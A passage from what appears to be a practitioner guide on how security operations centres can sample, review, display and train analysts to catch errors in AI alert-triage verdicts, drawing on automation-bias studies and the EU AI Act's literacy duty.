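Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe how the monitoring company Expel samples its analysts' work every day. Expel picks 20 of about 500 alerts at random, along with five of about 30 investigations and all two or three incidents. An inspector reviews each using a check sheet. The sample sizes come from an industrial standard for inspecting batches of goods, which ISO has published in a new edition as *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). A day's alerts pass if the sample contains no more than four defects.

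Reviewing 20 alerts a day is a good way to find common faults, such as an analyst skipping a step. Expel, for example, noticed that its analysts were investigating Amazon cloud alerts in different ways and automated that work. But finding no misses in 20 alerts only supports the claim that the miss rate is below 15%. To make a claim about rare missed attacks, a SOC has to pool its daily samples, and reaching 3,000 alerts would take 150 days. If the AI model or its instructions change in that time, the earlier results may no longer apply.

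The 3/n rule also holds only if the reviewer recognises every missed attack. If reviewers can see the AI's verdict and catch only 54% of its misses, as in Bono's trial, the SOC would need about 5,600 clean reviews instead of 3,000. If they catch 83%, as analysts without AI did, it would need about 3,600. Blind review is therefore more worthwhile for a sample than for the whole queue, because each sampled alert represents many others that nobody will reopen.

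To keep the review blind, the SOC has to mix the alerts the AI closed with some that it escalated. If reviewers know that a queue contains only closed alerts, they know the AI's verdict on every one.

Even a large sample of closed alerts can contain no missed attacks when the AI's recall is poor. Where one alert in 10,000 is an attack, an AI that closed every alert would be wrong only once in 10,000 closures. A random sample of 3,000 closures would contain no errors about 74% of the time, so an error-free sample wouldn't show whether the AI catches every attack or none. Sampling works much better for reported emails. In the worked example, 24 of 880 benign verdicts were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain at least one of them about 94% of the time. For rarer attacks, the SOC can have its own testers stage some and count how many of the resulting alerts the AI closes.

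### Sampling more where a miss would cost most

A SOC can learn more from the same number of reviews by dividing its closures into groups and sampling some more heavily. One group should contain the closures where a missed attack would do the most harm, and another should contain those most likely to be wrong.

Alerts that the AI closed after every search came back empty belong in the second group. In ALERT-BENCH, the five methods together made 1,148 such closures, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts in the test, so these alerts were about as likely to be attacks as they were before the investigation. But the other 391 missed attacks were among closures where at least one search had found something, so a SOC shouldn't sample only closures where every search was empty.

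Suppose that an AI closes 10,000 alerts in a month and analysts have time to review 500 of them.

| Group of closures | Closed | Reviewed | Missed attacks found | Estimated total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment systems and administrator accounts | 500 | 250 | 1 | 2 |
| Others where every search came back empty | 1,500 | 150 | 3 | 30 |
| All the rest | 8,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The analysts found four missed attacks in 500 reviews, or 0.8%, but that overstates the overall rate because they reviewed a larger share of the closures where they expected trouble. To correct for this, the SOC multiplies each group's misses by the number of closures each review represents. In the group with empty searches, each review represents ten closures, so three misses count as 30. The fourth miss counts as two, so the estimate for all 10,000 closures is 32 missed attacks, or about 0.3%.

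The zero in the last row does not rule out missed attacks. By the 3/n rule, 100 reviews with no misses suggest only that the miss rate is below 3%, and 3% of the 8,000 alerts would be 240 missed attacks. The SOC should keep reviewing some of these alerts every month and add up the results, because an attacker may well start on a system that nobody considers important.

When an AI is new, the SOC has no results of its own to help it choose which verdicts a person must review, so it should review more of every kind. Bugal told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an AI's completed decisions.

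### When a second check is independent

For the most serious decisions, a SOC can require two people to approve. The second approval helps only if that person might reach a different answer from the first, and evidence from hospitals suggests that such independence is rare. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of studies on medication safety, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second. Those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

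The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish checking before looking at what the first nurse did. In a SOC, the second analyst would start from the alert and the logs, without seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's notes, and record a verdict before comparing it with theirs.

In the email example, a second reviewer helps much more when they judge independently of the first. If two blind reviewers each miss 17% of the 24 attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 3%, which is less than one email. If the second reviewer always copies the first, four attacks still get through. The real figure would be somewhere in between, since an email that fools one analyst is more likely to fool another.

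Two-person review can't cover everything, for the same reason. If either reviewer could escalate an email, about 58% of the harmless ones, or nearly 500 of the 856, would become false alarms. Two-person approval makes more sense for a small number of decisions, such as closing an alert about a stolen administrator password or shutting down a server that customers depend on.

A second AI is cheaper than a second person, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Tsegai and colleagues ran five methods on one model, and all five missed the same 26 attacks. If the methods' errors had been unrelated, all five would have missed only about nine of the same attacks. Escalating an alert whenever any method did so would still have caught 65 more attacks than the best method alone, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms.

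For a second AI to be reasonably independent, it should be a different model, run its own searches and not see the first AI's verdict. Even then, both models can fail if they read text that an attacker wrote to mislead them.

The SOC should also be careful when the two AIs agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked members of the public to make predictions about strangers, such as whether someone had a high income, and then showed them advice from AIs, in some cases from three. When people who saw three AIs had first answered correctly, they kept their answer in 60–75% of cases if two AIs were wrong and the third disagreed with them, but in only 21–42% if all three agreed on the wrong answer.

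Each AI was right 70% of the time, so giving more weight to unanimous advice was partly sensible. Still, an analyst who sees two AIs call an alert benign may be even less likely to catch a shared mistake. It's safer to use a second AI to select alerts for human review, sending on those where the two disagree, and to add some where they agree to the blind sample.

### Signs that review has become a formality

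A SOC can require a person to approve every verdict and still get almost no real review. Three signs of this are easy to find in the SOC's records.

An override rate near zero is one sign that review isn't working. At the error rates in Bono's trial, reviewers who could see the AI's answer would overturn about 133 of the 880 benign verdicts, or 15%, though most of those changes would be mistakes. Other kinds of alert will have different rates, so a SOC needs its own baseline. It can get one by sending some of the same closures to blind reviewers, who can't see the AI's answer. If they find missed attacks that the ordinary reviewers had approved, the ordinary review isn't working, whatever its override rate.

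Review times of a few seconds are another sign. Someone who approves 880 benign emails in two hours spends about eight seconds on each, which isn't enough to read the message and check its links. A few long investigations can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of instant approvals, so the SOC should count the reviews that were too short for the reviewer to have opened the evidence.

The last sign is identical case notes. Some repetition is normal when the same harmless alert comes up every night. But if the notes don't name anything the analyst checked, the SOC can use its access logs to see whether the reviewer opened the evidence.

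Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation, but when all three appear together, reviewers probably have more verdicts to approve than they can check. Telling them to be more careful won't give them more time. Analysts in the trial spent 1.8 minutes on a harmless email, and at that rate a reviewer can properly check about 67 benign verdicts in two hours. The SOC should choose those 67 deliberately and record the other 813 as closed by the AI, so that nobody later assumes a person checked them.

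## Presenting AI output so that analysts can check it

Reviewers can check more AI verdicts if each check takes less time, which depends partly on how the screen presents the verdict. A link to the right log entry can replace several minutes of searching, while a fluent paragraph defending the verdict may save no time and only make it sound right. The main test of a display is therefore whether it speeds up checking or only makes the verdict more convincing.

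### When explanations help

Many experiments have found that AI explanations either leave over-reliance unchanged or make it worse. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. If an AI answers a question about a text, for example, reading its explanation can be as much work as reading the text, so people have little reason to check it.

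Researchers tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. However, explanations of security alerts are rarely as easy to check as a route through a maze, where anyone can see whether it goes through a wall.

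*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a maze with three exits, where the AI recommends one and draws the route to it. The paper predicts that showing only this route would help people little, whereas showing the shortest routes to all three exits would let them compare the options. Similarly, an analyst who sees an explanation of why an alert could be harmless also needs to see the strongest argument that it is an attack.

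*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations can increase over-reliance. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions, with answers from a fictional AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. With clickable sources, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so software that highlights contradictions may help.

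*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the style of explanation changed how much people relied on an AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People were best at telling the AI's correct predictions from its incorrect ones when they saw no explanation.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 user studies and attributes many of the contradictions in this research to differences in tasks and in users' expertise. It notes that experts depend less on explanations of single recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data. This is a reason to give experienced analysts quick access to the logs before giving them more written explanation.

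### Explanation styles in alert triage

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation on simulated alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed first answer |
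|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

An explanation of the third kind might be that the alert would have a lower priority if the outside address were not on a list of known threats. This kind gave analysts something specific to check, but people found it the most tiring. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

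With 24 people judging four alerts each, the gap between the best and worst displays comes to about 16 judgements out of 96. Rajhans didn't include a group without explanations or report separate results for alerts where the AI was wrong, so the better displays may have helped people catch errors or just made them more likely to follow good advice. Rajhans also reports higher "trust calibration" for the last two displays, but that score came from a questionnaire about trust, so a high score shows that people trusted the AI, not that they trusted it only when it was right.

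### Whether analysts can trust sources and reasoning

Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted the AI to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its answers. Others doubted this would protect them. One analyst warned that "source citations are not always reliable", and a security engineer pointed out that a model can give plausible reasoning for a wrong answer.

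*Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which models' answers followed social biases that their written reasoning never mentioned. It adds that this reasoning is usually too long for people to review. Displaying all of it would therefore give analysts more to read without reliably showing what drove the verdict. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to track what AI agents do, argues that these methods should instead show which evidence supports an answer and where errors entered the work.

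AI output is easier to check when it separates what the model wrote from what ordinary software retrieved. Banstola and colleagues built a university agent that at first described its lookups in text. The descriptions were accurate, but analysts wouldn't accept them, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then had software open each source page and attach a screenshot, which the text-only model could not have invented. Analysts used the agent on almost no tickets in the first four weeks and on 47.9% in the last four. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the tickets that had them.

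Only three tickets came before the researchers added screenshots, and they later improved the report's layout too, so the study can't isolate the effect of the screenshots. They also measured how much analysts used the agent, not how many of its errors they caught. A genuine screenshot of a clean reputation page can make a wrong closure look better supported if the agent never opened the decisive record. Analysts still need to check whether the record proves the sentence next to it.

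### Asking for the analyst's judgement first

A milder option than blind review is a screen that asks for the analyst's own judgement and then shows the AI's.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this order on 150 members of the public. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment of the last one contradicted the evidence. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and half judged it afterwards.

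| Results when the AI was wrong | Own judgement correct | Correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first, then saw the AI's assessment | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI's assessment, then judged | 37% | 34% |

People who hadn't yet seen the wrong assessment did much better. Most of their advantage disappeared once they saw it, and the remaining gap of nine points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). Only 25 of the 150 endorsed the AI's wrong answer, but judging by the counts, another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong.

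In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, those who judged the cases before seeing the AI's assessments again gave more accurate ratings. The AI was wrong on three cases. After seeing its assessments, 31% of the people who judged first were right on all three, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI first.

If this carries over to security, a SOC should save each analyst's first judgement, so that the analyst can't silently replace it, and send disagreements with the AI to someone else. Agudo and colleagues also suggest using the AI as a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling disagreements. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right when the AI was wrong, and this rule would have sent all 49 cases for review.

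Judging a case before seeing the AI's output may reduce accuracy when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63% of participants who saw the AI's output first got both of the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. The second experiment found no significant difference.

Agudo and colleagues didn't report how long the extra step took. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts took a little over half a minute longer on a harmless email when they couldn't see the AI's verdict. At roughly that rate, judging first would add about an hour for every 100 emails, plus the time to compare answers. It would add far more time to an alert that takes 45 minutes to investigate by hand. For alerts like that, the analyst could judge from the evidence the AI has gathered, with its verdict hidden. This keeps most of the time saved on searching, but it won't reveal evidence that the AI failed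 to find. The extra step may be most useful on busy shifts, since in the puzzle experiments the timer raised over-reliance more when people saw the advice first.

AI tools can also leave out the verdict. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) describe their own experiment, in which pilots chose where to divert a flight. A table that highlighted problems at nearby airports led to less over-reliance than a finished recommendation, and decisions took about as long. Pilots decided faster only when they had both the table and the recommendation. *ContextBuddy* (2025) applies a similar idea to security alerts by showing evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one.

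Whichever order a SOC uses, the screen should make "not enough evidence" as easy to choose as the other answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 800 people, who withheld judgement about 30 percentage points less often when offered AI advice. Their accuracy also fell, by 17 points when nothing was at stake and by 11 points when something was.

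### Confident wording and confidence scores

People may also respond to how certain the AI sounds. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, watched people triage a series of alerts in a simulated SOC. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive, and they shifted towards automatic acceptance faster when they saw several high-confidence outputs in a row. Those who received misleading advice early tended to keep overriding the AI, even after its advice improved.

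These findings are plausible, but the study's evidence is only suggestive. The study reports no sample size or effect sizes, and not all the participants were SOC analysts. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behaviour, so it is unclear how only some of them could have met early errors.

A numerical score looks more objective than confident wording, but the analyst needs to know what to do with it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Under that assumption, escalating is the better choice once the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

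They simulated analysts by applying fixed rules to the scores of two detection models on a public set of network records. With the simpler model, escalating records that scored at least 50% missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. Correcting the scores to match how often attacks occurred, and then escalating at 9%, missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms. A third rule escalated only at 70%, to represent analysts who misread raw scores, and missed 32,490 attacks.

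The simulation involved no human participants, though the researchers have planned a study with 40. It shows what happens when analysts use a lower threshold, but not whether a better display would lead them to use it. An extra safeguard that escalated uncertain alerts, those scoring between 45% and 55%, had no effect because the 9% rule had already escalated all of them.

The screen should show the SOC's escalation threshold beside each alert's score. Otherwise, an analyst might close an alert marked "12% chance of attack" because 12% sounds low, even though the SOC escalates anything above 9%. Comparing the score with the threshold works only if about 12 in every 100 alerts with that score turn out to be attacks. A language model's "high confidence" label isn't guaranteed to match how often the model is right, so the SOC should compare these labels with the outcomes of past cases and remove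 them if they don't match.

### One alert on two screens

Suppose that at 18:42 on a Thursday, someone grants administrator rights on the payroll server to an account. The AI labels the change benign because the company has approved a payroll upgrade that requires a new administrator.

| Part of the screen | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Top | "Benign, 96% confidence" | The alert and the evidence, with the AI's verdict hidden until the analyst chooses "attack", "harmless" or "not enough evidence" |
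| Searches run | "All relevant logs reviewed" | Upgrade requests, past 7 days: 1 found. Server logins, past 24 hours: 6 found |
| Empty results | "No suspicious activity detected" | Other alerts on the server, past 24 hours: 0 found |
| Raw records | "Source: IT change system" | Links to the upgrade request, the six logins and the log entry for the new administrator |
| Strongest evidence against a benign verdict | Not shown | The request names a different account and starts on Saturday |
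| What the AI could not see | Not shown | Where the person who made the change connected from, because the search of the remote-access log failed |
| Closing the alert | One click | One click and a line giving the analyst's reason |

On the poor screen, the analyst would have to find the upgrade request, and nothing suggests a reason to look for it. On the better one, the analyst can open the request with one click and see the wrong account name and date within seconds. These discrepancies don't prove an attack, since an administrator may have started early and used another account. The analyst should phone the person responsible for the upgrade and get the remote-access log. If nobody can explain the change, the analyst should escalate.

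Ordinary software should fill in the searches, results and links. It should distinguish searches that found nothing from searches that failed, as the record that Tsegai and colleagues designed for AIDA does. Analysts can't rely on a model to list the sources missing from its analysis, so the SOC can write down which sources each type of alert needs, and software can mark any that weren't searched successfully.

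Finding the evidence against the verdict is harder to automate. The model that gave the verdict may choose a weak objection, and analysts will learn to skip that line if it's rarely useful. A separate model, like AIDA's Adversary, might do better. The screen also needs to stay short, with links to longer records.

This layout follows from the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole. A SOC should therefore test any new screen on cases with known answers, including some where the AI is wrong. Suppose analysts using the old screen accept 90% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones. If they accept 95% and 55% on the new screen, the change has mainly made the AI more convincing. If they accept 90% and 20%, they are catching more errors without rejecting more good advice. Asking analysts which screen they trust more wouldn't distinguish between these two results.

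## Training analysts to catch AI errors

Blind review and better screens still depend on analysts who can recognise an attack that the AI has called benign. Swimlane, which sells security automation software, surveyed 500 security staff in the US and UK in 2026, all at organisations that already use AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. In Bono's phishing trial, however, only 54% of the analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict caught the attack.

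### Confidence and performance

The 2026 SANS survey is less favorable: two-thirds of its respondents said that AI had misdirected them in the past year. This doesn't contradict the other result, because people who know that AI misled them have found the mistake, though perhaps too late. A survey leaves out the errors that matter most, since an analyst who dismissed a real attack on the AI's advice and never heard of it again would report no misdirection.

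Neither survey tested anyone's ability to catch errors. The sponsors also have opposing interests, because Swimlane sells to SOCs that want to automate, while SANS sells training. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* reports that analysts' over-reliance on AI was Swimlane respondents' top concern about using more AI, though many of them may see it as a problem other people have.

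People can also be poor judges of how AI has affected their work. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students before and after they used AI on a diagnosis. Accuracy rose for 65 of them and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so these ratings did not show whether the AI had helped. A SOC therefore has to test its analysts to know whether they catch AI errors.

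### Whether training reduces automation bias

Researchers disagree about how much training can reduce automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that the bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, propose four conditions for keeping the bias in check in a SOC, including training on automated systems, but their list isn't based on a trial.

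The closest recent test involved doctors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

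Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If those errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

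Twenty hours of training clearly didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also can't separate the effect of following wrong advice from the effect of missing out on good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial, in which trained physicians scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. The cases in the two trials may have differed in difficulty, but physicians who got wrong advice half the time may still have done better than they would have with no AI.

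A later trial suggests that other safeguards can help even people who have been trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three different models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. But the traffic light did some of the checking for them, so the gain doesn't show that they got better at checking.

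Senior analysts need training too, because experience only partly protects them from AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

### Meeting failures during practice

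Older experiments in Berlin compared people who had only heard that an automated aid could fail with people who had seen it fail.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students first learned to find faults by hand. They then practised with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults for half the students, who also got feedback on which faults they had found.

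Each student then worked for 100 minutes. When the aid first failed to raise an alarm, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures during practice. At the next silent failure, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned from one real failure what they hadn't learned from the warning. The groups had about ten students each, but the first difference was statistically significant.

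The lesson didn't carry over to another kind of error. At the end, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, about equally in both groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which people who had met wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm. A security course in which the AI only misreads evidence may leave analysts no better at noticing when it hasn't opened a log.

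Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), ran a larger version with 88 students. They again told every student that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. Half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 accepted it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses until then (20.4%).

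Trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but the students who had seen it fail kept checking almost everything. That is encouraging, but the longest sessions lasted only about two hours, and nobody knows whether the habit would last through months of mostly correct verdicts.

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six hadn't checked all the information they needed. The other five had opened every relevant reading, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what the readings showed. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A SOC that checks only whether an analyst opened the right log would miss this kind of error.

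Warnings did little in these experiments, and practice with failures cut errors sharply but did not eliminate them. These results are compatible with the pessimistic review if "prevented" there means eliminated, and Manzey co-wrote both the experiments and the review. The participants were students using a simulator, so how much security analysts would benefit is still a guess.

### What a course can teach

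A course can cover facts about AI, the typical failures of a particular tool, and how much to doubt a given answer. The facts are the easiest to teach. Analysts need to know that a language model can invent a source, that a confident tone is not evidence, and that an attacker can plant text for the model to read. A short talk can cover this, but in the Berlin experiments, most people who received only factual warnings still missed the first silent failure.

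Knowing how a particular tool fails is more useful because the analyst then knows where to look. Examples of such failures include the university agent's false malware report and ReAct's tendency to close alerts after empty searches. A SOC can compile a list of these failures from its own overturned verdicts and should revise it whenever the vendor changes the model.

Bromiley, the SANS instructor, told Help Net Security that a classroom can teach failure modes, what to verify before acting, and how to run an AI system in parallel with existing work to see where it drifts. Bromiley thinks lectures can't teach calibration, the ability to judge how much doubt a particular output deserves. That takes repetition, which good training compresses into a setting where "being wrong is cheap". SANS sells courses, so Bromiley's admission that lectures have this limit is somewhat more credible, and the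 Berlin results are consistent with it.

Ordinary work is a poor way to get that repetition, because analysts seldom learn whether they were right to close a case. They need to practice on cases with known answers.

### A compulsory programme

No SOC appears to have tested a full programme like this in a published trial. The steps below follow from the experiments, and their numbers are starting points.

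1. Before analysts may close alerts with AI help, they work through about 20 failure cases. These include a log the AI never searched, a wrong conclusion from complete evidence, a summary without the decisive detail and a false malware report. Sound verdicts go in too. The analyst decides first and then sees the answer.
2. After that, each analyst gets about one seeded error a week in the live queue, among real alerts.
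3. For part of each month, every analyst investigates alerts from start to finish with the AI switched off. Beginners do this for longer.
4. Twice a year, the SOC compares each analyst's results with a pass mark based on errors caught, not on attendance or a quiz.

The safest way for a SOC to seed an error is to copy a past attack, move its dates forward, make its logs searchable, and attach a benign verdict. Nobody should change the verdict on a live attack. Software should tell the analyst that the case was an exercise as soon as they record a decision, before anyone locks an account or contacts a customer. Analysts should know that some cases are seeded, but not which ones.

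Trainers should give feedback immediately and point out where the evidence was. Asking analysts to write down the value they saw, such as the destination address or login time, helps distinguish those who never opened the log from those who opened it but didn't notice the evidence. The first group needs a better search routine, but more searching won't help the second, who may be checking without paying attention.

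The test must also count rejecting a correct AI verdict as an error. Otherwise, analysts could score 100% by escalating everything. An analyst who fails should get more practice and have a second person check their closures for a while. Punishment would probably teach analysts to escalate whenever they suspect a test.

### How many seeded errors are enough

A SOC that tests analysts on ten seeded attacks before training and ten after can't reliably tell whether its programme works. Suppose analysts miss 46% of seeded attacks before training, the rate in Bono's trial for people who saw a wrong benign verdict, and the SOC hopes training will cut that to 17%, the rate for people without AI. It might see five misses before training and two after, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 35% of the time even if training did nothing.

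The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ (0.46 − 0.17)²

n = 7.84 × 0.3895 ÷ 0.0841 ≈ 37

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 39, so about 40 in each group is a sensible target. Eight analysts who each get one seeded case a week would reach 40 in five weeks. At 45 minutes per investigation, the median in Prophet Security's survey, those cases would take 30 hours.

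Smaller improvements take many more cases to detect. If training cut the miss rate only from 46% to 30%, the SOC would need about 140 cases in each group. The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but one analyst's decisions tend to be alike, so 40 decisions by two analysts are weaker evidence about the team than 40 by eight. If the later cases are easier, the miss rate will fall even without training, so the SOC should assign cases to the two periods at random.

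Judging one analyst requires a different calculation. The table compares two analysts whose true rates of catching seeded attacks are 83% and 54%.

| Seeded attacks | Pass mark | Chance that the stronger analyst passes | Chance that the weaker analyst passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 9% |
| 20 | 15 | 89% | 5% |

With ten cases, nearly a quarter of strong analysts would fail by chance. Twenty cases are fairer, and an analyst doing one a week would finish them within the six months between assessments.

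If the team's catch rate rises only for the kinds of error it has practised, the exercises have become too predictable. The SOC should leave some types of error out of the exercises and use them only for testing. It should also track how often analysts reject sound AI verdicts, because planting errors frequently can make an AI seem less reliable than it is.

### The practice that routine alerts used to provide

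Training has to make up for the practice that analysts lose when AI does routine work. Junior analysts used to learn what normal looks like by working through the same phishing lure dozens of times. In the Swimlane survey, 24% of respondents said that AI had limited their ability to build skills. Swimlane's chief executive, Cody Cornell, acknowledged that routine work had been one of the ways analysts learned the fundamentals.

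Managers may not notice the loss of skill, because the people affected still find their work satisfying. Among respondents who said AI had held back their skills, 91% found their work more satisfying with it, compared with 92% of those who said it had helped them learn. The survey can't show whether either group's skills changed. Of all respondents, 47% expected the profession to become harder to enter, mostly because of higher entry requirements. If they are right, beginners would need more skill but have fewer chances to acquire it.

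Medicine offers some evidence that unaided skill can decline. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports a study of endoscopists who used AI to find growths in the bowel. After they began using it regularly, the share of examinations without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28% to 22%. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall. Van Zyl also describes a predicted "inhibition to upskilling", in which trainees who follow AI recommendations never develop the skill. This is closer to the worry about junior analysts.

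*The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. It reports on 64 junior eye doctors who had two weeks to build a system that identifies cataracts, a technical project outside their usual work. With ChatGPT-3.5, 28 of 32 finished, compared with eight of 32 without it. AI helped more beginners finish, and someone who completes a project has more to learn from than someone who gets stuck early. But finishing a task with AI doesn't show that someone could do it alone, which an analyst must be able to do when the AI is wrong.

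Both effects are probably real, and which one dominates may depend on how the beginner uses the tool. Asking what a PowerShell command does can teach an analyst to read the next one, while accepting a finished verdict teaches much less. A SOC could therefore let juniors ask the AI for explanations from the first day but hide its verdicts until they have recorded their own. It can then check whether they are learning by measuring their catch rate during the periods without AI. If a junior's rate hasn't improved after six months, the SOC should return routine alerts to that analyst for a while, even though the AI would clear them faster.

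### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to make some effort to train their staff. It began to apply on 2 February 2025 and originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). The European Commission later proposed dropping the direct duty. The European Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

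The amended wording took effect on 27 July 2026 and still applies in December. Organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, taking into account those people's knowledge and experience and the context in which they use the AI. The article now states that organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that contractors count, so the duty covers outside analysts hired to run a company's AI tools.

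A SOC still has the AI literacy duty even if a person approves every verdict. Commission guidance from before the amendment, summarised in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), gives no exemption for a human in the loop and treats literacy as more important for people in that role. National authorities gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026. According to OKdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, penalties vary by country and no single course or certificate is compulsory.

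The Act has a stricter rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk: the people who oversee them must have the necessary competence. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure. An ordinary alert-triage tool probably falls outside that list, but a SOC that protects a power grid should take legal advice.

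Article 4 therefore doesn't require seeded errors, work without AI or a pass mark, and a SOC could probably comply with much less if the training suited its analysts and tools. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. After a missed attack, a record of which errors each analyst caught would be more useful than an attendance list.

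## Setting rules for responsibility and for how far AI may act

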